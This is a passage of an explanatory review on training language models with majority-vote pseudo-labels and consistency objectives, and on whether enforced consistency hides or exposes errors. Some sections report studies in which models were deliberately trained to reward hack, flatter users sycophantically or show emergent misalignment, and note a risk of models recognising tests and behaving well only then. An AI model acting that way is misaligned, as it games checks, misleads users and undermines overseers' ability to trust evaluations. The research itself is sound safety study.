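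Wilson and colleagues compare the combined change that majority-vote rewards make to a model with the change that true labels would have made. The difference has two parts, shrinkage and misdirection. Shrinkage is the fraction of the correct change that is missing, and it has much the same effect as a smaller training step. Misdirection is the size of the change at right angles to the correct one, divided by the size of the correct change. If true labels would move the model 10 units east, but majority-vote rewards move it 9 units east and 2 units north, shrinkage is 10% and misdirection is 0.2.

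Misdirection depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. A hundred equal errors in the same direction add up to 100 times the size of one, but if their directions are unrelated, the total is typically only about 10 times the size of one, because most of them cancel. The formula for misdirection, R, is

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is now the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority answer. The terms s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients. The terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors align with one another and how closely the correct gradients align with one another, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.

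The table gives R when 30% of the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the correct gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the correct gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors average out in a large enough batch, however many there are, but errors in the same direction skew the result somewhat at any batch size. As with agreement between several sources, how the errors are related matters more than how many there are.

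In practice, the errors were almost unrelated. Among questions with a correct majority, the correct gradients had an average alignment of 0.022. The errors averaged 0.0004 or less, about the same as gradients from random rewards. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the average change from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the change from true labels, within the margin of error. This part of the study compared single steps from the original models, not full training runs.

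In a second experiment, Wilson and colleagues varied the pattern of wrong rewards while keeping their number the same. They took answers from Qwen3-1.7B with correct rewards and reversed some of the rewards, either at random or by marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the resulting average change and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.

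| Approximate share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values above 1 are due to sampling error. Random reversals did not change the direction of the change, because they favour no particular kind of answer. If each reward r has a probability ε of becoming 1 − r, its average value is (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The added ε is the same for every answer, so it cancels when training compares each reward with the average. The remaining signal is weaker, at 40% of its original strength when ε is 30%. By contrast, the length rule favours short answers on every question, so its errors add up. With 30% of the rewards reversed under this rule, the change pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

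In longer training runs, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error that majority voting makes. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse when half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on problems about graphs and grids. Llama learned the wrong answers in mathematics almost as easily as the right ones, so the number of errors a model can tolerate also depends on what it has already learned.

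Training with true labels can produce a better model than training with majority-vote rewards, even when single steps of the two methods are nearly equivalent. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment on MATH-500, 20 steps with true labels raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while 20 steps with majority-vote rewards raised it to 77.2%. The accuracy of single answers rose by 26 percentage points with true labels and 24 with majority-vote rewards. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably.

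Larger batches did not clearly reduce the gap. After ten steps, true labels were about as far ahead with 512 questions per batch as with 256. Small errors may have accumulated instead. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors were slightly aligned and added up a little faster than unrelated errors would have. The full training runs covered only one model, with two runs for each kind of reward. In other studies, Qwen models also improved with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gains may have little to do with the labels.

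### Misconceptions and repeated questions

Lock-in and cancellation can both occur in the same training run, with the model settling on wrong answers to some questions while the combined changes improve its answers to others. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both outcomes in a small Qwen model trained on competition problems. After training, the model solved some problems that the initial vote had got wrong, perhaps because reasoning carried over from related problems. It also lost some correct answers that the initial vote had found.

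Both theories predict trouble with widespread misconceptions. Suppose a model believes that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. If most of its samples repeat this mistake, the model will tend to settle on a wrong answer to each question about falling objects. The errors will also push the model in similar directions, so adding more such questions will not cancel them out.

Under the misdirection formula, a few such questions can do as much harm as many unrelated mistakes. If ten questions in a batch of 256 share a misconception and the alignment of their errors is 0.5, with the other values as before, misdirection is 0.19. That is almost as much as the 0.22 caused by unrelated errors on about 77 questions. The alignment of 0.5 is hypothetical, and Wilson and colleagues have not tested their prediction on real misconceptions. The model that answered 0 to different science questions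 may be an extreme case of a shared error, but Rahman and colleagues did not measure its gradients.

The theories also give reasons to worry about training many times on a small set of questions. The model has more chances to settle on a wrong answer to each question, and the same wrong label can push it the same way whenever the question returns. Errors cancel out less because 32 questions repeated a hundred times are less varied than 3,200 different questions. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect true labels to have a particularly large advantage when training repeats the same questions.

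In experiments by He and colleagues, however, training was more stable on small sets. They trained a model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions, with 32 questions per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 questions, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. Training used each question 600 times with the smallest set and only about once with the largest, so repetition alone cannot explain the collapse.

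He and colleagues then chose 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answers to all 32 questions were wrong and the model was becoming steadily more certain of those answers, as the lock-in theory predicts. Yet its scores on two sets of competition problems improved.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a few questions changes the model only locally, and they found that its answers stayed closer to the original model's after training on 32 questions than on 512. Another possible reason is that the model soon reaches full agreement with itself on a small set, after which the rewards no longer change it. They did not train a model on the same 32 questions with true labels, so the experiment does not test whether true labels would have helped more.

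## Training a model to answer alike when the prompt changes

Majority-vote rewards compare a model's repeated answers to a single prompt. Other methods train the model to give the same answer to different versions of a prompt when the differences don't affect which answer is right, such as a question with and without a hint from the user. The model can become consistent by changing its answer to either version, so the effect on accuracy depends on which answer is used as the target.

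### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method that targets this and similar biases. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, which contains nothing likely to mislead the model.
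2. Sample the model's answer to it.
3. Add a misleading cue to the prompt, such as a user's wrong opinion.
4. Train the model to give the answer from step 2 when it sees the prompt with the cue.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes activation consistency training (ACT), which compares a model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers a network computes in each layer as it processes a prompt. ACT treats the activations on the clean prompt as a fixed target and trains the model to reduce the squared distance between them and the activations on the prompt with the cue. Neither method needs anyone to supply a correct answer.

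*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the other prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. The table shows what BCT does in four cases, assuming training works perfectly and leaves the clean answer unchanged.

| Answer to the clean prompt | Answer with the cue, before training | Answer with the cue, after training | Result |
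|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 7 | The model stops agreeing with the wrong opinion |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | No change |
| 14 | 7 | 14 | The model starts agreeing with the wrong opinion |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | The consistent error remains |

If a model is right on a share a of the clean prompts and a share b of the prompts with cues, training it to perfect consistency, so that it always keeps its clean-prompt answer when a cue is added, changes its accuracy on the prompts with cues by a − b. With b at 60%, accuracy rises by 30 points if a is 90% but falls by 20 points if a is 40%.

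Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has an advantage over procedures that start with only two contradictory answers, because the person who builds the prompts knows which prompt contains the misleading cue, and the model's answer without the cue is usually better. This knowledge helps only if the cue is misleading. A model that learns to ignore all users' opinions will also ignore a user who gives the correct answer.

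Chua and colleagues tested nine forms of biased reasoning. Training a model to resist one of them also reduced the other eight, so the method may help with biases that nobody has yet identified. It still needs a prompt without the bias it trains against, and for some biases no such prompt exists. For example, a model may favour options in a certain position, but a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order.

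Irpan and colleagues applied both methods to sycophancy and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. BCT gave the stronger defence against jailbreaks, although they had expected training on activations to work better. ACT had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. They also point out that the data for consistency training do not go out of date, because the current model generates its own training answers.

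### Voting across different wordings

When prompts differ only in wording, none is obviously the clean version, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains the model towards its majority answer. If a model answers "yes" to seven wordings of a question and "no" to three, the method trains it to answer "yes" to all ten. A second part of the loss averages the model's probabilities over the wordings that most confidently produced "yes" and pulls its probabilities on the other wordings towards that average. Training skips any question where no single answer is given to more than half the wordings.

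An earlier method, swarm distillation, trains a model to give more similar answers across wordings of a question, whether or not those answers match the majority. Hejabi and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using eleven datasets with 4 to 15 wordings per question. They measured agreement between pairs of wordings, and accuracy as F1 averaged over the wordings.

| Training method | Average change in agreement | Average change in F1 |
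|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Majority label only | +11.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.6 points | +8.9 points |

The majority label accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

The gains depended on how often the majority was right. The table shows the Qwen model's scores on five of the datasets before and after training.

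| Dataset and task | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze, choosing the end of a story | 85.2%, 97.3% | 85.4%, 96.3% |
| HellaSwag, choosing the next sentence | 50.9%, 77.0% | 35.4%, 70.3% |
| CB, judging whether one text entails another | 46.7%, 50.3% | 31.7%, 31.8% |
| WSC, working out what a pronoun refers to | 74.3%, 75.2% | 42.4%, 41.7% |
| WiC, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 85.0%, 87.0% | 11.5%, 10.0% |

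CB, WSC and WiC were also the datasets on which the model's majority labels were least reliable before training. On WiC, its initial answers to different prompts agreed 85% of the time, but their F1 was only 11.5%. Llama showed the same problem on WiC, where agreement rose by 5.6 points with training while F1 fell by 5.6 points.

Training on one dataset usually helped on others. Hejabi and colleagues tested the Qwen model on 80 combinations of training and test datasets, and F1 rose in 74 of them. They left out CB, WSC and WiC as training datasets because the method had worked poorly on them, so the result applies to cases where the majority labels were fairly good. The model also improved on prompt wordings it had not seen in training.

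Hejabi and colleagues trained the models without correct labels but selected them by F1 on held-out labelled questions. Someone without labels would lack this safeguard.

### The case for training on consistency directly

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should make consistency a general training objective instead of treating each failure separately. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, but a sycophantic response can look reasonable until someone compares it with the response to a user with a different opinion. The researchers expect that training on several kinds of consistency might teach a model to respect other consistency rules, as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones.

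Their proposal uses the score φ, which is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for a contradiction. In its simplest form, training maximises

L(θ) + λ × (average φ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is an ordinary objective that scores each answer separately, and λ sets the weight of consistency. Another version samples answers from the model, discards the inconsistent groups and trains on the rest.

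The term L matters because φ has trivial solutions, such as answering 14 to both versions of the divisor question. Pres and colleagues say training should generally keep a loss tied to correct data or rewards, to prevent such solutions. If L includes the labelled answer 7, it penalizes a model that answers 14.

Their formal definition is looser than this condition because it also allows L to be a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Such a penalty can stop a model from giving every prompt the same answer, but it favours the earlier model's answers, such as 14, whether or not they are right.

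Pres and colleagues discuss several practical objections:

- Consistency training may only move the difficulty, since someone has to write the rules and collect related prompts. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer, and that language models can do much of this work.
- A model may become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They propose training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour.
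- Strict rules may hurt performance on tasks that need flexibility. They accept this as an open question, but argue that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if the model becomes easier to audit.
- Researchers have often built structure into networks by hand, only for larger general-purpose networks to overtake them. They reply that their method places constraints on a model's behaviour and leaves its architecture alone.

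Pres and colleagues also consider two safety risks. If people judge consistency from a model's explanations, training may reward explanations that merely sound plausible. And a model that must behave consistently in every situation may develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They think that models trained to describe their own behaviour faithfully would be easier to oversee, but theirs is a position paper and they do not test this.

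### Starting from a model that already misbehaves

Africa and Mani, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to models with known faults. They deliberately trained open models to misbehave in four ways:

- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grading of a task instead of doing it, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations
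- spurious correlation, here a habit of rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mention "ambiance"
- sycophancy, here agreeing with wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors.

For each of four behaviours, they trained five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each, and two 70-billion-parameter models once each. This gave 4 × (25 + 2) = 108 misbehaving models. They then applied seven methods, which they collectively call "consistency training".

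| Method | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Of three sampled answers, the one the model considers most probable |
| Diverse decoding | Of three answers generated in different ways, the one a separate ranking model prefers |
| Multi-view consistency | The direct answer, if it matches the model's answer in at least one other format |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own first draft |
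| Self-rewarding | The model's answer, preceded by the score the model gives it |
| BCT | The model's probabilities on the clean prompt |
| ACT | The model's activations on the clean prompt |

Of the seven methods, only multi-view consistency, BCT and ACT compare responses to different versions of a prompt. The combined results therefore apply to a wider family of methods, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

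The next table shows how often the misbehaviour became less frequent, with the average change in percentage points for BCT and ACT.

| Behaviour | Average rate before | Runs with a reduction, all seven methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% (111 of 175) | 100% of runs, −55.2 | 95% of runs, −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% (115 of 160) | 95% of runs, −17.2 | 95% of runs, −17.5 |
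| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% (86 of 173) | 30% of runs, +9.5 | 70% of runs, −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% (43 of 174) | 10% of runs, +18.8 | 35% of runs, +10.0 |

Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training usually reduces reward hacking and emergent misalignment, usually increases sycophancy, and has no systematic effect on spurious correlations. They report 602 runs, but the counts in the table add up to 682. Omitting either BCT or ACT, which had 80 runs each, would explain the difference.

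The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the significance tests treat every run as independent, even though several methods started from the same misbehaving model. The percentages also count only reductions, so a run with no change counts against the method.

The large reductions under ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. On the MMLU exam, where random guessing scores 0.25, models trained with ACT averaged 0.28 and those trained with BCT averaged 0.26, compared with about 0.52 for the other five methods. A model that has lost most of its abilities may be unable to exploit a grading system. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the other methods' runs average only 0.25 to 0.42 when broken down by model.

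Damage could also distort the sycophancy results, because the language model that judged the answers had to label even an incoherent reply "agreed" or "corrected".

### What plain self-training explains

Training a model on its own answers might change its behaviour even without a consistency check, so Africa and Mani added a control. They had the model answer each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then trained it on these answers without scoring or comparing them. The table compares this plain self-training with the five methods that generate training answers, leaving out BCT and ACT.

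| Behaviour | Plain self-training: runs with a reduction | Plain self-training: average change | Five methods: average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 70% | −7.1 points | −9.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 80% | −0.8 points | −1.8 points |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +1.2 points | −0.3 points |
| Sycophancy | 30% | −0.7 points | +4.2 points |

Plain self-training, the control, reduced reward hacking almost as much as the five methods did on average, so most of their benefit probably did not come from enforcing agreement. Diverse decoding was an exception and reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

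Average sycophancy rose only with methods that selected or revised the model's answers. This suggests that selection or revision causes the increase, but the evidence is limited. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than the control did. Most of the methods also sampled their answers with some randomness, while the control did not, which could have contributed to the increase.

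Africa and Mani also tried choosing answers with an external reward model, a program trained to rate responses. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was small, at 1.5 points. Choosing answers with an external reward model can therefore favor sycophantic ones, as can choosing them by the model's agreement with itself.

### Why the sycophancy results differ

The increase in sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. Averaged across the five answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Most chatbots have had such training, so the average across all models may overstate their risk of becoming more sycophantic. The comparison did not include BCT or ACT.

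Africa and Mani give a related explanation for why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani started with strongly sycophantic models, which they say often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts.

This explanation fits the a − b calculation but is incomplete. A clean prompt that only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 contains no opinion to agree with, so the model's answer can be wrong but not sycophantic. Because Africa and Mani do not report how often the clean answers were right, their results do not show whether BCT and ACT copied wrong answers or increased sycophancy in some other way.

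### Stable and brittle behaviour

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training reinforces stable misbehaviour and weakens brittle misbehaviour. If a model flatters the user however a question is worded, training it to answer consistently reinforces the flattery. The same training may favour the honest answer when a model exploits a grading system in one answer but not in the next.

Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, so how common a behaviour is cannot explain the difference by itself. The model's sycophantic answers did follow a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while its reward hacks varied widely. Africa and Mani also compared the training answers from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model, and the two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison measures how much two models differ,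 and the theory is about how much one model's behaviour varies when the prompt changes.

Their mathematical result covers a narrower case, in which a method samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be sycophantic, this selection increases sycophancy. For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 80% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A single answer is then sycophantic 60% of the time. If the method samples two answers and keeps the higher-scoring one, that answer comes from the high-scoring half 75% of the time, so it is sycophantic 70% of the time.

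In most of the experiments, however, scores had little connection with misbehaviour. In one case, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across score groups, too little to explain the large changes after training. Keeping the best of several answers did not reduce reward hacking more reliably than using a single answer. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a general shift in the kind of answers the model trains on, but say there is still no full causal explanation.

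Results from the larger, 70-billion-parameter models complicate the theory further. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit grading systems more coherently, which would make the behaviour stable. They did not test this, and the ten runs for each behaviour started from only two misbehaving models. A stronger test would be to measure how well each behaviour persists when the prompt changes, and use that to predict whether training will increase it.

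The setting is also artificial. The models learned sycophancy from about 20 arithmetic examples, and misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training may be more stable or less stable than this. The study did not cover deliberate deception, which Africa and Mani expect to be stable. They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards, on a model of the size that people will use.

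## Whether enforced consistency makes failures easier to predict

Enforcing consistency can change how well people can anticipate a model's mistakes, even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. "Predictable failure" can mean any of three things:

- Someone can flag a wrong answer before using it, without knowing the right one.
- The same error recurs every time the model gets the same question.
- One known error indicates which other errors to expect.

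Enforcing consistency tends to make errors recur and to make one error more useful for predicting others. But it can make errors harder to detect, because it reduces disagreement between a model's answers, which is one of the few warning signs available without an answer key.

### How stability can hide errors

Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions several times each. The model gives the same correct answer every time to 70 of them and the same wrong answer every time to 10. Its answers to the other 20 vary and are right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who discards the answers that vary keeps answers to 80 questions, 70 of which (87.5%) are right.

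Now suppose that training makes the model stable without teaching it anything. It settles on the right answer to 10 of the 20 unstable questions and on a wrong answer to the other 10. Accuracy is still 80%, but all 100 answers are stable, and nothing distinguishes the 20 wrong ones from the 80 right ones.

When answers can be withheld, the original model gives 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the stable model gives 80 right and 20 wrong. The original model is more useful if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

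The stable model is easier to test with an answer key. A single test finds all 20 of its errors, and the same 20 recur in the next run. The original model also makes about 20 errors per run, but only about 15 of them recur in the next run, made up of the 10 stable errors and half of the others. A developer can therefore list the stable model's errors and correct or block them, if users ask the questions that were in the test.

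In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured these shares in real models. They asked each question on a multiple-choice general knowledge test ten times and called a model's answer stable if at least nine of the ten responses matched. The table gives some of their results. Higher temperatures make a model's word choice more random.

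| Model and temperature | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Unstable | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, stable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 0.3 | 43% | 10% | 47% | 59.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% | 64.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80.5% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 82.6% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 82.3% | 88% |

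Llama 3.3 70B resembles the stable model in the example. Nearly all its errors are stable, so withholding its unstable answers hardly improves accuracy. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B is more accurate overall than the base version, but its stable answers are less accurate. In IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, however, stable answers were about as accurate in the base version (71%) as in the instruction-tuned version (73%).

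The two Qwen rows differ only in temperature, so comparing them isolates the effect of stability. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made the answers more stable without changing what the model had learned. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, while the share of questions with a stable wrong answer rose from 10% to 15%.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but a model can word a free answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure disagreement between meanings:

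1. Sample several answers to the same question (ten in their main tests).
2. Group together answers that entail each other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.33 if nine answers agree and one differs, and 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two meanings.

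The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are errors that depend on the random choice of words. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

Across six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79.0% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The entropy of the exact wordings scored 69.1%, a method that asks the model whether its answer is true scored 69.8%, and a classifier trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers scored 68.7%. Semantic entropy needed no such labels, and refusing to answer the questions with the highest entropy made the remaining answers more accurate.

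Disagreement is therefore a useful but imperfect warning sign. Some false alarms come from the grouping step. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings. More fundamentally, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

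### Errors that repeat identically

*Too Consistent to Detect* examined wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. On a set of science questions, errors that varied between samples were far less common in larger Qwen and Llama models than in smaller ones. Repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The researchers then tested several error detectors on four models and two sets of questions. Each test had two versions, one in which all the wrong answers were repeated errors and one in which they all varied. The table gives the range of scores, where a score is again the probability that a detector ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one.

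| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a classifier trained on another model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

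Semantic entropy fails to detect repeated errors almost by definition. These errors have an entropy at or near zero, while some right answers vary and score higher, so the detector can do worse than guessing. The decline in the other detectors is more informative because they do not compare samples. Repeated errors were harder to distinguish from right answers even for a classifier with access to the model's activations.

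Adding a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often share errors doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models had to choose from a short list of wrong options. The classifiers needed labelled examples for training, so this remedy relies on outside information about correctness.

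The share of errors that semantic entropy misses depends heavily on the task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the share of wrong answers for which all the samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. The probabilities of individual words still carried some information about these errors on six of seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the errors, depending on the dataset, looked less uncertain on this measure than the median right answer. An uninformative measure would give 50%.

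### Agreement without matching accuracy

Majority-vote training can turn varying errors into repeated ones, because it rewards whatever answer a model gives most often. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using either majority votes or true labels. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster with majority votes than with true labels and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy then levelled off at around step 125.

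Training on majority votes raised the model's accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, but training on true labels raised it to 62.7%. If the upper limit on agreement was close to 100%, the model trained on majority votes must have given the same wrong answer nearly every time on most of the problems. Comparing its samples would then reveal few of its errors.

The gap in accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, so the model trained with true labels could have learned some of the answers. The gap was also much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which reached 33.0% with majority votes and 34.1% with true labels.

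Yang and colleagues also tried to preserve some disagreement by giving less weight in training to questions on which the model produces very few different answers. Together with changes to the voting, this made agreement rise more slowly and kept it lower. The weighting itself raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of five models. They did not test whether the remaining disagreement helped identify errors.

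### What one error reveals about others

Consistent errors are easier to generalise from. Suppose a model follows the rule that no fish has feathers, and a tester finds that it classifies swallows as fish. The tester can predict that it will also classify them as featherless. If the model often broke the rule, it might classify swallows as feathered or featherless.

Liu and colleagues' results for LoGIST, their method for handling rewritten premises, allow a rough estimate of this effect. When Llama got a problem wrong in its original form, it also got the rewritten form wrong about 62% of the time without LoGIST and about 83% of the time with it. These estimates assume that whenever the two answers differed, one of them was right.

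With LoGIST, an error on either the original or rewritten version of a problem became a better predictor of an error on the other. But comparing the two versions would flag about 17% of the errors on the original problems, down from about 38%. LoGIST also made the model more accurate on the rewritten problems.

### The consistency dilemma

Many automated systems have a model review its own work, so a developer might prefer a model whose reviews agree with what it produced. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) investigated whether such models are more reliable. The study asked ten models to produce something with a specified property and then judge, in a separate prompt, whether it had that property. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. In another, Gemini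 2.5 described a football pitch's six-yard line as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that it had all these attributes.

The twelve tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. Mancoridis and Hitzig rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement varied substantially between models, and accuracy on the original benchmark questions did not explain the differences.

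They then compared agreement with how often models reproduced 215 physician-validated mistakes in medical advice. In one case, a patient's seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week. The model recommended contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the patient needed immediate same-day contact or emergency care.

Models whose answers agreed with each other more often also reproduced more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. In the statistical model, a 0.1 higher agreement score is associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

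This analysis used 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but the relationship appeared only between models. Mancoridis and Hitzig dropped Gemini 3 because its API was no longer available, which apparently left nine models, several of them successive versions from one company. The p-value was 0.036 after accounting for the grouping by model, but rose to 0.236 when they left out one of the twelve tests.

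That test asks a model to support a right answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then to judge whether the reasoning is incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect it to medical mistakes in which models omit urgent warnings. But a model passes by recognising that something is missing, which should make such omissions less likely. The connection therefore does not explain why higher scores were associated with more mistakes.

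Another possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they review. Such a model would score well on many of the tests and could also give poor medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

A correlation across nine or ten models can show that high self-agreement does not guarantee safe medical advice. It is weak evidence that more consistent models generally make more mistakes, because the models differ in many other ways. In the forecasting studies, more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The medical correlation also does not show that making a particular model more consistent would cause it to make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe the medical analysis as observational.

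Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made on it. The estimated effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was wide. Each agreement score averaged only twelve tests, so random variation could have hidden a real relationship. So far, the score does not help users decide which of a model's answers to distrust.

### Recording contradictions instead of removing them

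Developers can also leave contradictions in place and use them as information. Allen and colleagues do this by asking separately whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted, which gives four possible combinations of replies.

| | The model can refute the claim | The model cannot refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can verify the claim** | Conflicting evidence, no verdict | True |
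| **The model cannot verify the claim** | False | Too little evidence, no verdict |

In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, since people had reached the continent long before Columbus. A single query asking whether the claim was true or false would have forced the model to pick one.

Allen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims. The single query gave a verdict on every claim.

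| Benchmark and models | Macro-F1, single query | Macro-F1, separate queries | Claims with a verdict, separate queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

Separate queries raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.062 but left about 46% of the claims without a verdict. They also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

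The comparison favours separate queries, because their macro-F1 covers only the claims that received a verdict. A fairer test would have let the single-query method withhold its least certain answers too. Still, the separate-query method seems to have withheld verdicts on the right claims. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy and assume that both methods did equally well on the claims with a verdict, the single query was right on only about 53% of the rest, compared with 50% for guessing.

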